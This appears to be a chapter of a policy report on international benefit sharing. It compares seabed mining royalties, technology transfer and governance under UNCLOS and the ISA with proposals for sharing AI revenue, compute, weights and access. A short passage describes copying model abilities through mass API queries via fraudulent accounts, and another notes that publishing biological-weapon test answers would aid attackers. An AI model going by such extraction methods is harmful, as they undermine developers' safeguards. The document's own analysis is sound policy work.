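When η is 1, country A's population share of 0.1 is multiplied by ten because its income is a tenth of the average. A therefore scores 1, against 1.2 for B and 0.125 for C. The scores add up to 2.325, so A receives 1 ÷ 2.325, or 43 percent, of the revenue. This comes to $4.30 for each person in A and 86 cents for each person in B, where incomes are five times as high. When η is 2, each person in A receives 25 times as much as each person in B.

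The study sets η at 1, a value it infers from the UN's regular budget, to which richer countries contribute more per person. It treats those contributions as an income tax and calculates how progressive the tax is. An advantage of this method is that governments agreed on the UN scale without thinking about seabed money, so nobody could have skewed it for that purpose. But a government's willingness to pay a little more towards the UN's running costs is weak evidence of how it would want to divide a large sum.

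With η at 1, Ghana, which has 0.44 percent of the members' population, would receive 0.66 percent of the money, and India would receive about 31 percent. The Finance Committee of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) was concerned about such wide differences, and the ISA responded with two alternatives. One sets a minimum and a maximum share. The other, the preferred option in the study, uses a geometric mean to bring the shares closer together.

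Squires developed the geometric mean further in a 2025 report to the Finance Committee. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, reconstruct the new formula as

Sᵢ = (Pᵢ × Mᵢ × ωᵢ)^⅓ ÷ Σⱼ (Pⱼ × Mⱼ × ωⱼ)^⅓

Here Mᵢ is the country's score on the UN's Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which measures exposure to shocks such as storms and falling export prices. The weight ωᵢ (omega) is meant to compensate for disadvantages outside a government's control. Because of the cube roots, a country with 1,000 times another's population gets only ten times as much money, other things being equal, which greatly helps small islands.

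The reconstruction calculates ωᵢ by predicting a country's income per person from its circumstances and dividing the prediction by the world average. A country whose circumstances predict a high income therefore gets a larger share, which is odd because η has the opposite effect. South Africa receives 1.4 percent and Tanzania 0.9 percent, although Tanzania is poorer and has slightly more people. This makes the results for individual countries less reliable than the total.

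### What six mines would pay

Mpoto Bombaka, a specialist in international law, and Tippet, an economist, published their estimates in February 2026. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned the work. The two researchers assume that three mines open in 2028 and three more in 2031, all paying the 2 and 6 percent royalties from the MIT model. They deduct $13 million a year for the ISA's administration and a quarter of the royalties for compensation. The figures below are annual averages in millions of 2018 dollars.

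| | 2028–30 | 2031–35 | 2036–56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Contractors' part, before their costs | 5,439 (98%) | 12,096 (96%) | 15,087 (94%) |
| Royalties to the ISA | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Left for member states | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Average African state | 0.344 | 1.775 | 3.448 |
| Average Pacific island state | 0.046 | 0.241 | 0.468 |
| Brazil | 2.334 | 12.169 | 23.638 |

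The contractors' share falls from 98 to 94 percent as the mines move to the higher royalty. (The study's summary mistakenly pairs the 94 percent with the 2031–35 figure.) Zambia would get $281,000 a year from the first three mines, or about 0.001 percent of its GDP. The Marshall Islands would get $11,000, while foreign fleets pay it about $31 million a year to fish for tuna. Repaying the members' past contributions would use up roughly the first two years' money.

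Greenpeace has used the results to argue for a moratorium. Shiva Gounden, its head of Pacific work, said that Pacific people "would sacrifice the most and receive the least". Greenpeace's interest as sponsor is a reason to check the assumptions, but most of them come from the model built for the International Seabed Authority (ISA) and from a 2023 paper by Wilde and colleagues. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet multiplied that paper's two-mine estimates by three. The ISA had also expected early payments to be too small for major projects. If anything, the timetable is optimistic, since governments would have to finish the mining rules very soon for mines to open in 2028.

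The comparison with the contractors is less informative because their revenue is before the cost of building and running the mines, and nobody outside the companies can estimate their profits reliably. If these costs took 75 percent of gross revenue in 2036–56, the surplus would be about $4 billion a year, and the ISA's $963 million would be 24 percent of it. If costs took 90 percent, the ISA would get 60 percent of the surplus. A royalty that is a small share of sales can therefore be a heavy burden on a mine that barely makes a profit.

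The study also leaves out an extra payment, under discussion at the ISA, that would even out differences in the taxes contractors pay at home. This payment could raise the total, but probably not enough to change the main finding that each state would receive very little.

### The proposed Common Heritage Fund

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) proposed a fund as an alternative or an addition to cash payments, because the money might achieve more if pooled when each state's share would be very small. A government might not spend cash on its people, and would have little reason to spend it on things that mostly benefit other countries, such as deep-ocean research. In July 2025 the ISA's Assembly asked for a fuller plan for the proposed fund, now called the Common Heritage Fund, as "one of the possible ways" to share revenue.

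In *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, the consultant Charles Cooper recommends a trust account inside the ISA with two channels for grants. The first would reserve a sum for each eligible country, using a formula based on population, income and vulnerability, and the country could draw on its sum only by submitting a suitable proposal. The second would pay for research and training centres.

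Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that such a fund turns the owners of a common resource into applicants for grants, and that countries with more scientists and officials will write better applications. They also point out that the Finance Committee's 2024 draft rules put administration, the Enterprise and compensation ahead of the fund and guarantee no minimum payment. Some of the research might benefit mining companies, which would otherwise have to pay for it.

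Cooper partly meets these objections. Reserved sums would stop a well-staffed ministry from taking another country's money, and the plan would bar the fund from paying for work that is the contractors' responsibility. Countries could also apply for up to $15,000 to help prepare a proposal, which is more than the Marshall Islands' estimated yearly share from the first three mines. But the reserved sums are upper limits, so a government that never submits a suitable proposal would get nothing from this channel.

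### Two and six percent of AI revenue

On the $100 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached by July 2026, a royalty at the seabed rates would raise the following:

- 2 percent: $2 billion a year, or about 25 US cents for each person on Earth.
- 6 percent: $6 billion a year, or about 75 US cents for each person.

This amount is before any administrative costs or compensation, but it is still much more than the seabed would yield, since six mines at full production would leave member states with about 9 cents per person. Under the basic formula with η at 1, Ghana would receive 0.66 percent of $6 billion, or about $40 million.

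These sums are trivial as payments to individuals, but $6 billion a year is more than the UN's regular budget. The case for pooling the money in a fund is therefore stronger for AI than for the seabed, which would raise far less. AI revenue could also grow enormously, and at $1 trillion the same rates would raise $2.50 and $7.50 per person.

The royalty would be harder to collect than one on seabed minerals. The ISA could weigh a shipment of metal and look up its price, but Google earns money from AI partly through advertising and would have to separate that income from the rest of its revenue. If a developer sold access through a cloud company, a carelessly written rule would charge both companies on the same sale. Models that a company uses only internally bring in no sales revenue. Developers that are losing money would still owe a royalty on their sales, as an unprofitable mine would.

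### Windfalls and levies

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI developers promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these ever become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Unprofitable companies would pay nothing under the clause. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, so a company may agree to terms it would later refuse.

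A clause could take nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a developer with $100 billion in profit would owe nothing. At $1 trillion it would owe $8.8 billion, about $1 per person on Earth, and at $3 trillion it would owe about $371 billion, about $45 per person. The clause would therefore raise nothing in most scenarios and a large amount in a few, whereas a royalty would raise money immediately.

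OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on voluntary promises. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It abandoned the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent instead. The nonprofit may do well from this exchange, but OpenAI settled the new terms with investors and American officials. The people around the world who might have benefited from the old promise had no vote.

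A tax would be harder for a company to renegotiate. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the government might take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue a company earns from its model and redistribute it. On $100 billion of revenue, this would raise $3 billion. However, Amodei was describing a national tax, and governments usually spend tax revenue on their own citizens, so sharing it abroad would require either a treaty or an unusually generous government.

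Governments could also charge for compute. A levy of 10 cents for each hour that a chip is in use would raise $876 million a year from a million chips running constantly. Inspectors who count chips could check the amount without seeing a company's accounts, and the levy would also cover models that a company uses only internally. If the levy covered only frontier training runs, it would raise very little. The training run in the earlier example, with 30,000 chips running for three months, would use about 65 million chip-hours and raise $6.5 million. A levy on all chips would charge a university's cancer research the same hourly rate as a chatbot unless the treaty exempted some users, and companies would then try to qualify for the exemption.

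### A claim on something people made

A miner who pays a royalty shares revenue from minerals that no one made. Because frontier models are made by people, their owners may reasonably ask why other countries should get a share of the revenue.

Even if supplying training data entitles people to some payment, that wouldn't justify anything like the ISA's formula. People in rich countries wrote a disproportionate amount of the text online, so payments proportional to contributions would go mostly to them. Tanzania would receive far less than under a formula based on population and poverty.

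The seabed's compensation for land-based producers suggests another argument, based on losses instead of ownership. The Philippines earns roughly $40 billion a year from call centres and other outsourced office work. If AI took a twentieth of that business, the loss would be $2 billion, as much as the 2 percent royalty would raise for the whole world. Compensation would go to the countries that AI had harmed most. However, governments do not normally compensate a foreign industry for losing customers to a better product. They agreed to compensate land-based producers partly because an organisation they belong to would license the competing seabed mines. The Philippines would have a stronger case if an international body licensed training runs under an AI treaty.

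A country can also tax AI sales to its own residents without a treaty. Britain charges large online platforms 2 percent of the revenue they earn from British users, and France charges 3 percent. Such taxes are easy to justify because the sales depend on the country's customers, courts and infrastructure. But the United States objects to them, and Canada dropped its own in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Poor countries would also collect little because their residents spend little on AI.

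The closest precedent for AI is Article 82 of UNCLOS, which covers resources that belong to a state. A coastal state has exclusive rights over the minerals, oil and gas of its continental shelf, even where the shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from land. Under Article 82, it must pay a share of what it produces beyond 200 miles, through the ISA. Payments start in the sixth year of production at 1 percent of the value produced and rise by one percentage point a year to 7 percent. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral are exempt.

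Coastal states accepted this duty to pay as part of a bargain. Many other governments thought that the outer shelf should be common heritage, and Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet explain that the payments compensated these governments for recognising the coastal states' rights. The duty to pay therefore did not require the shelf to be a commons.

An AI treaty could include a similar exchange. The United States might share some revenue if other countries agreed to enforce its limits on training, so that developers could not escape them by moving abroad. Every country with enough electricity for a large data centre would have something to offer, but those with more bargaining power would get more. The Netherlands, where ASML makes machines essential to chip manufacturing, could demand much more than Malawi. A formula like the ISA's would correct this only if the strongest members agreed to use it.

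The payment schedule would need to change too. Article 82 charges nothing for a site's first five years, and the MIT model charges a reduced royalty for a mine's first five. These concessions suit an oil platform or a mine, which takes years to recover its cost and then produces for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, so if the five years restarted with each new model, few models would stay on sale long enough to owe the full rate.

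## Sharing technology and access

Many developing countries wanted to mine the seabed themselves, but in the 1970s they lacked the ships, machines and survey data. Royalties would not have solved this problem, so the 1982 text of UNCLOS promised them sites and equipment as well as money. Industrial countries rejected much of this bargain, and a 1994 agreement removed or weakened most of it.

### The seabed bargain of 1982

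Under Annex III of UNCLOS, each application for a mine would also produce a site for a second one:

1. The applicant proposed an area large and rich enough for two mines. It divided the area into two parts of equal estimated value and gave the ISA its survey data on both.
2. The ISA had 45 days to choose one part and reserve it. The applicant could get a contract only for the other.
3. The Enterprise, the ISA's own mining company, could mine the reserved part, alone or with developing countries. A developing country could also apply for it.
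4. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, the contractor had to sell it the technology it was using itself, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms".

The first two steps work like one child cutting a cake and another choosing a slice. An applicant did not know which part it would keep, so it had no reason to make one worse than the other. The ISA also got a surveyed site without paying for a survey.

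The contractor's duty to sell to the Enterprise applied to designs, manuals, training and technical advice as well as machines. A contractor could use another firm's equipment only if that firm promised in writing to sell to the Enterprise too. The duty lasted until the Enterprise had been producing commercially for ten years. A developing country that applied for the reserved part could also invoke the duty.

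### What the 1994 agreement removed

In January 1982 President Reagan said the United States would not accept compulsory transfer of private technology. The United States also objected to limits on seabed production, its lack of influence in the ISA's Council, and a future review conference that could change the mining rules without its consent. In April the UN conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and, like Britain and West Germany, declined to sign.

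American companies did not want to equip a competitor. Member states were to lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine in proportion to their UN contributions, so the United States would have covered about a quarter. The US government also believed that American companies could already mine under the freedom of the high seas, without accepting these terms.

The complaint about technology was somewhat overstated, since the contractor would have been paid and commercial arbitrators would have settled disputes about the terms. But a unique machine has no market price, and a seller who cannot refuse to sell has little bargaining power. A company also can't take back know-how once a competitor has learned it.

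By the early 1990s commercial mining looked distant, and the convention was about to come into force with hardly any industrial countries in it. Developing countries accepted the following changes:

| | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must sell it if the market does not supply it | The Enterprise buys it or gets it through a joint venture; the ISA may ask contractors and their sponsors to cooperate |
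| First mine | Member states finance it | No duty to finance it |
| Form of operation | Alone or with partners | Joint ventures at first |
| Reserved site | For the Enterprise or developing countries | The same, but the contractor that gave up the site has first refusal on a joint venture there |

A contractor that gave up a reserved site may apply for it if the Enterprise has not done so within a set period of at least 15 years, but must offer the Enterprise a partnership. The 1994 agreement overrides the convention where they conflict. The agreement had 155 parties in March 2026, according to the annual report of the International Seabed Authority (2026), and the Authority's other 17 members follow it in practice. The agreement brought in most industrial countries, though not the United States.

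### An enterprise with two employees

In May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of an interim director general, Eden Charles, and one research assistant, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). It is still part of the Authority's secretariat. When the Council approves another operator's mine or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise, it must consider making the Enterprise independent. A joint venture must follow "sound commercial principles", which neither agreement defines. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Russia and India raised this at the July session.

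In such a venture, the partner would bring the money and the technology, while the Enterprise would mainly contribute a reserved site. Charles reported "very encouraging" talks with one possible partner, but others were reluctant to proceed without mining rules. The main technology transfer event in his report was a webinar for member states in February.

The reserved sites have attracted more interest. The Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold contracts for reserved sites. So does China Minmetals, a state company, because China counts as a developing country. In September 2025 the Bahraini arm of Impossible Metals, an American start-up, applied for another. A day later, Charles told the ISA that the Enterprise did not object. A system meant to help developing countries become miners has also helped foreign companies obtain sites that others had surveyed. The sponsoring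 country may earn fees and gain some expertise, but it does not necessarily learn to run a mine.

Applications made outside UNCLOS now overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites. If the applicants mined these sites, the Enterprise would lose the only asset it can offer a partner.

The reservation rule did produce sites and data, but the Enterprise has lacked the money and technology to use them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI in their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). A country that receives many chips may gain little if it lacks engineers and data.

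### Antarctic results and training places

Article III of the Antarctic Treaty requires much less of those who share. As far as is "feasible and practicable", governments exchange research plans, exchange scientists between stations, and make their observations and results freely available, but they do not have to hand over equipment such as ships or drills. In the 1980s, despite the Cold War, Soviet teams drilled a deep ice core at Vostok station, French scientists analysed it and American aircraft helped with transport. The resulting record of past temperatures and carbon dioxide became important evidence about climate change.

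The article sets no deadline for publication and no penalty for withholding results. It works reasonably well because scientists want to publish anyway and their results have little commercial value. Frontier AI developers don't want to publish their training methods, which have considerable commercial value.

Seabed contractors must also pay to train people from developing countries. In the year to March 2026, 11 contractors offered 70 places, including research at sea, master's degrees and engineering placements. This training is useful but small in scale, and the number of places is a poor guide to what trainees do afterwards. In July the African Group asked for an assessment of whether the training had built lasting expertise in the trainees' countries.

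AI fellowships would raise the same question. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A fellowship could therefore end up supplying staff to the developers that paid for it, unless the researcher had a good job to return to.

### Sequence data in the High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty of 2023, officially the BBNJ Agreement, deals with information that anyone can copy. The treaty covers marine life beyond national jurisdiction, including genetic material that might lead to a drug or an industrial enzyme. Once a laboratory has sequenced an organism's DNA, it can send the sequence anywhere as a text file, and other researchers may never need the organism itself.

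The High Seas Treaty came into force on 17 January 2026. It reached 100 parties on 23 September, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The first conference of the parties will meet in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. It will set up the secretariat and decide how to activate the treaty's funds, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). The sharing rules have therefore been used very little so far.

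A research team must give notice before it collects samples, normally six months ahead, and receives an identifier that stays with the samples and data. Within a year of collecting them, it reports where it will deposit both. Anyone who then uses the material or data must ensure they are in a public repository within three years of starting. Users also report publications, patents and sales, the last only if that information is available. *The Novel Notification Information System for Marine Genetic Resources* calls this a "light touch" system and finds many open questions about how it will work.

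Sharing money is harder, because a researcher may compare a million sequences before developing one product, and nobody can say how much each one contributed. The treaty lets the conference choose among several kinds of payment, including a fee based on a country's overall level of activity. Until it decides, developed countries pay into a fund in proportion to their contributions to the treaty's budget. An AI treaty could use the same approach for published research, whose contribution to a particular model is just as hard to trace.

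Rometius and Wang (2025), in *Unlocking the global commons*, welcome the inclusion of sequence data but criticise the treatment of derivatives, such as a compound that an organism makes but contains no genes. Using a derivative can trigger a duty to notify, but the rules on collection and access do not cover it. The AI counterpart would be a model trained on another model's answers, which a rule about sharing or protecting weights could easily fail to cover. Rometius and Wang also find that earlier promises to transfer knowledge, including those in UNCLOS, have had inconsistent and often limited results.

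The rules on genetic resources exempt military activities. They also apply to the use of older samples and data unless a country opts out, as Belgium did in a declaration reproduced by the legal database i-law. Countries negotiating an AI treaty would have to decide whether its sharing duties covered military models and models trained before it came into force.

### Six things an AI treaty could share

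Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. One is economic growth in poorer countries. Another is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, since a leading state might offer benefits in return for support or for compliance with safety rules. These motives favour different things:

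| What states share | Nearest precedent | What the recipient can do | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Reserved seabed site | Train or run its own models | Yes, if the provider keeps the chips |
| An international laboratory | The Enterprise | Help decide what to build | Partly, by ending its funding |
| Access through an interface | No close precedent | Use a finished model | Yes |
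| Open weights | Public sequence data | Run, study and change a model | No |
| Training methods | Compulsory technology sale | Build models more cheaply | No |
| Safety research | Antarctic scientific exchange | Test and protect models | No |

Reserved compute could not follow the seabed rule, under which a miner gave up half of an area that it had surveyed but did not own. If each chip and its share of the building cost $40,000, a company that gave up half of its 100,000 chips would lose $2 billion worth of its own property. Chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas a reserved nodule field will still be there in a century. It would make more sense to reserve a share of each year's computing time.

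At the speed assumed earlier, even 5 percent of that site's capacity would provide about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. Two such shares together would be enough for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the body running the reserve would have to limit what each user could do with its share. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can adjust or withdraw cloud computing time, which it cannot easily do with chips it has shipped abroad.

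**An international laboratory** would need much more money than the Enterprise has ever had. The run in the earlier example, which used 30,000 chips for three months, would cost about $130 million at $2 per chip per hour. The ISA's entire budget for 2025 and 2026 is $26.4 million. Matching salaries at frontier developers would add a great deal to the laboratory's costs.

The laboratory would also need something to offer companies, as the Enterprise offers reserved sites. A treaty could give it the sole right to train models above a certain size, which would give developers a strong reason to contribute their chips and methods. But their home governments would have to trust an international staff with the weights of the most dangerous models.

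### Why a model is not like ore

Sharing a model's weights creates a risk that sharing seabed nickel, or the money from it, does not. A tonne of nickel goes to one buyer, who cannot copy it. A government that shares weights keeps its own copy and adds another holder who might misuse the model or let someone steal it. If each holder had an independent 1 percent chance a year of having the weights stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft would be 1 percent with one holder, about 10 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Sharing the weights would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it.

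In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it described as a peaceful explosion. Dennis and colleagues mention "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of nuclear sharing that began in the 1950s, as a possible model for an AI bargain. Nuclear sharing did help persuade many countries to accept inspections, but India's case shows that a promise of peaceful use is not enough when the recipient controls the equipment.

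Sharing better training methods would weaken a cap on compute for every party at once, even if nobody broke it. Sharing could also encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that a country far behind may stay out of a race it expects to lose, but join once shared technology has narrowed the gap.

Seabed technology also had some military uses. In 1974 the CIA used a ship disguised as a deep-sea mining vessel to lift part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Article 302 of UNCLOS lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. That exception was tolerable in a mining treaty because most mining equipment had no military importance. In a treaty on sharing frontier models, it would let states withhold most of what they had promised to share.

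One answer is to share only fairly safe technology, such as tools for translation or diagnosing crop diseases. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with applications like these and with basic digital infrastructure. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so an internet connection may help many people there more than a better model would. But this is ordinary development aid, and much of the software is already free to download. A government asked to give up building frontier AI will probably want more in return.

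Safety research is a better candidate for sharing. An AI version of Article III could have governments exchange plans for testing models, send staff to work at one another's testing institutes and publish results. Rivals have shared safety information before. The United States shares data on satellite positions with China, because a collision would threaten both countries' spacecraft. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, which they had run through interfaces with some safeguards relaxed.

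Some of this research should not be public. If a test asks whether a model can help make a biological weapon, publishing the correct answers would help an attacker. A developer could also train its model on the published questions, which would make the test useless. Governments could share such tests with a few approved laboratories and publish only the scores.

### Access without the weights

Countries can use a model without possessing it, and this is the main reply to the danger of copying. A hospital in Ghana can send a question over the internet to a model in Virginia and receive an answer. The developer can screen requests, keep records and close the account of someone who asks for help with a weapon. The developer can also give different users different levels of access, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, separate versions of one model.

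The reply is right about the immediate risk, because an interface gives an attacker much less than a copy of the weights would. But some of a model's ability can still be copied through its answers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford paid less than $500 for about 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to make a small open model much better at following instructions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. Copying through answers is slower and less complete than copying a file, and the copier needs its own model and chips. Identity checks and limits on use can slow it further, though they would not stop a government that could open accounts through many companies.

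Access also leaves the recipient dependent on the provider. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. A foreign ministry that had built its services around those models would have had no say. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider could threaten to withdraw access to extract concessions on unrelated matters. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China and Russia. An access scheme with the same exclusions would offer nothing to China, whose agreement an AI treaty would need most.

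Price also limits access. In early 2025, a year's ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Price is the easiest problem to solve, since a treaty could fund subsidies or require lower prices.

Dependence is harder to solve because the power to cut users off also makes access safer than open weights. A treaty could set different rules for suspending an account and cutting off a country. The developer could suspend an individual account at once if it saw signs of misuse, but a government that wanted to cut off a whole country would need an independent panel's approval and would have to give, say, six months' notice. This would protect hospitals and schools from sudden political decisions. It would not physically stop the government from turning off the servers, so a recipient country would still be wise to keep an older open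 model in reserve.

Placing the servers in the recipient's country would reduce that risk but bring back the danger of theft. The developer could encrypt the weights and use chips that run only approved software, but a host government with a good laboratory might extract the chips' secret keys.

A treaty could instead borrow the delay from the High Seas Treaty and require developers to publish a model's weights after three years unless testers found that this was still too dangerous. The model's dangerous abilities would remain, but by then people may have learned to defend against them, or similar models may already be free to download. Recipient countries could keep and change the model, but it would be several generations behind. Delayed publication would therefore be a reasonable supplement to access but a poor reward for a country that could have built a frontier model itself.

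## Who decides, and what happens when a powerful state stays outside

Someone has to adopt a cap on training compute or a formula for sharing revenue and, later, change it. The Antarctic, seabed and space regimes give that power to different groups of states, and in each of them a small minority can stop most important decisions. None of them can give orders to a state that never joined. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) now faces that problem because the United States, which is not a party to UNCLOS, is considering whether to let a company mine the Area.

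### Three ways to reach a decision

The twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty have an unconditional vote. Under Article IX, a state that joins later has a vote only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by running a station. The 29 states with votes, called Consultative Parties, decide by consensus, so any one of them can veto a decision. They adopted the 1991 mining ban under this rule, so no state that could have opened a mine could complain that it had been outvoted. But in 2022 China alone blocked special protection for the emperor penguin.

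The ISA's Council has 36 seats. Consumers, investors and exporters have four each, developing countries with special interests have six, and the other eighteen are allocated to balance the regions. Each of the first three groups forms a "chamber", and the developing countries among the remaining members form a fourth. If consensus fails, most decisions of substance need two thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any one chamber can defeat them. Three states in a four-member chamber can therefore block a decision that the other 33 support. Mining applications are easier to approve. Once the ISA's expert commission recommends one, it succeeds unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it.

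UNCLOS requires the Council to adopt the mining rules themselves by consensus rather than by a vote. The Council agreed on rules for nodule exploration in July 2000, and the ISA has issued its nodule contracts under them. The consensus requirement is holding up the rules for commercial mining, on which far more money depends.

COPUOS, the UN space committee, also works by consensus, with no regulator beneath it. In 2019 it adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on keeping space usable. In June 2026 it could not agree on a report of its meeting. Bypassing the committee has not worked well either. When it failed to agree on principles for satellite television broadcasts across borders, supporters took their text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 107 votes to 13 in 1982. The United States, Britain and Japan were among the 13, and the principles have had little effect.

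### An empty seat for Washington

Other governments have kept a place for the United States on the ISA's Council for three decades. The 1994 agreement reserves one of the Council's consumer seats for the state that had the largest economy when UNCLOS came into force. In July 2026 Italy won a consumer seat on the understanding that it would give it up if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

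The United States can join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The Senate's foreign relations committee recommended joining in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote no, exactly enough to block it. An AI treaty would need the same two-thirds vote if a president sent it to the Senate, although presidents make many agreements by other routes. The seabed case also shows the risk of making concessions too early. Governments changed the treaty to meet American objections before the United States had committed to anything, and it remained free to stay out.

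Congress had already passed its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in 1980. It intended the act as an interim measure until a treaty regulated mining, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group. Under the act, an American company needs a licence to explore the international seabed and a permit to mine it commercially. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues both. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, but no commercial mining followed and the act fell into disuse.

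### One company, two regulators

The Metals Company is a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold ISA exploration contracts. In March 2025 it announced that its American subsidiary would apply under the 1980 act. The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral seabed mining would violate international law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits on the US continental shelf and in international waters. *Deep sea mining in 2026* (Murray 2026) reports that the company's share price rose 46 percent on the day of the announcement.

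In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for a licence and a permit together. The Metals Company soon did so, and NOAA received an amended version on 19 March. The application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, roughly the size of Latvia. The company estimates the area holds 619 million tonnes of wet nodules. The area overlaps the areas where the ISA has given the company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries the right to explore.

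The ISA opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. Carvalho wrote to 21 of them in January 2026. All replied that they had nothing to report, but two called the request unlawful. At the end of May, the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July, the Chamber allowed the inquiry to continue but ordered the ISA to give the companies information about the procedure behind it. It also ordered both sides to avoid making the dispute worse. The Chamber has not yet ruled on the main claims.

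In the same month, the Council extended the Nauruan subsidiary's exploration contract by five years, Mongabay reported. Under the 1994 agreement, a contractor is entitled to an extension if it has tried in good faith to carry out its plan of work but could not finish for reasons beyond its control. Greenpeace questioned the company's good faith because the application to NOAA drew on data collected under the ISA contract. Most governments that spoke wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and France, Germany and several others said that approval must not limit later action against the company. This was probably fair to the contractor, since the inquiry had not found anything yet, but it leaves the company free to seek American permission while keeping the ISA contract in case that fails.

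NOAA has advanced the company's applications but has not yet issued a licence. On 26 May it certified that the company was eligible for a licence under a second, exploration-only application. In August it announced that the combined application was complete (*Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026), and it held a public hearing on 13 October. On 30 September the Center for Biological Diversity and a Hawaiian conservation group sued over the May certification, saying that NOAA had failed to publish studies and other documents that the 1980 act entitles the public to see.

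NOAA had announced no decision on The Metals Company's combined application by early December, so Mathlouthi's (2026) claim in October that the United States "has begun to license commercial recovery" was premature. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The act also requires a final environmental impact statement before NOAA issues a licence. A July letter in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests* (2026) shows that NOAA had not begun public consultation on the statement for the exploration-only application. Two other companies, American Metal Resources and SeaX, were at a similar stage.

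A separate American auction on 19 November offered two seabed leases off American Samoa. Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) opposes the sale but notes that this seabed is under US jurisdiction, so the ISA has no authority there.

So far, American law has provided the strongest legal checks on the American project. A US court can overturn NOAA's certification, but the Seabed Disputes Chamber has no power over NOAA.

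### What binds a state that never signed

The American case rests on the rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The United States regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, so it sees no need for the ISA's permission. The 1980 act also disclaims any sovereign or exclusive rights over the deep seabed, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes. On this view, a permit regulates an American company without claiming territory.

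Opponents reply that the common heritage principle has become customary law. Customary rules are those that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and they can bind a state without a treaty. In December 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. Most states have since joined UNCLOS. But Congress recorded in the 1980 act that the United States had expected a future treaty to define the principle. A state that objects persistently while a custom is forming is usually exempt from it, and the United States has a reasonable claim to that exemption.

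The principle may also be only partly customary law. Völkerrechtsblog's *A New Liability Frontier*, on whether the United States could be legally responsible for breaching the principle, divides it into six core elements, beginning with non-appropriation. That element is the most likely to be customary, because no government claims the deep seabed as territory. A duty to apply to the ISA or share revenue through it is much harder to derive from custom, since the ISA exists only because of a treaty. The American position is weaker on exclusivity, because a licence under the 1980 act keeps other American companies out of the area, which looks rather like the exclusive right that the act disclaims.

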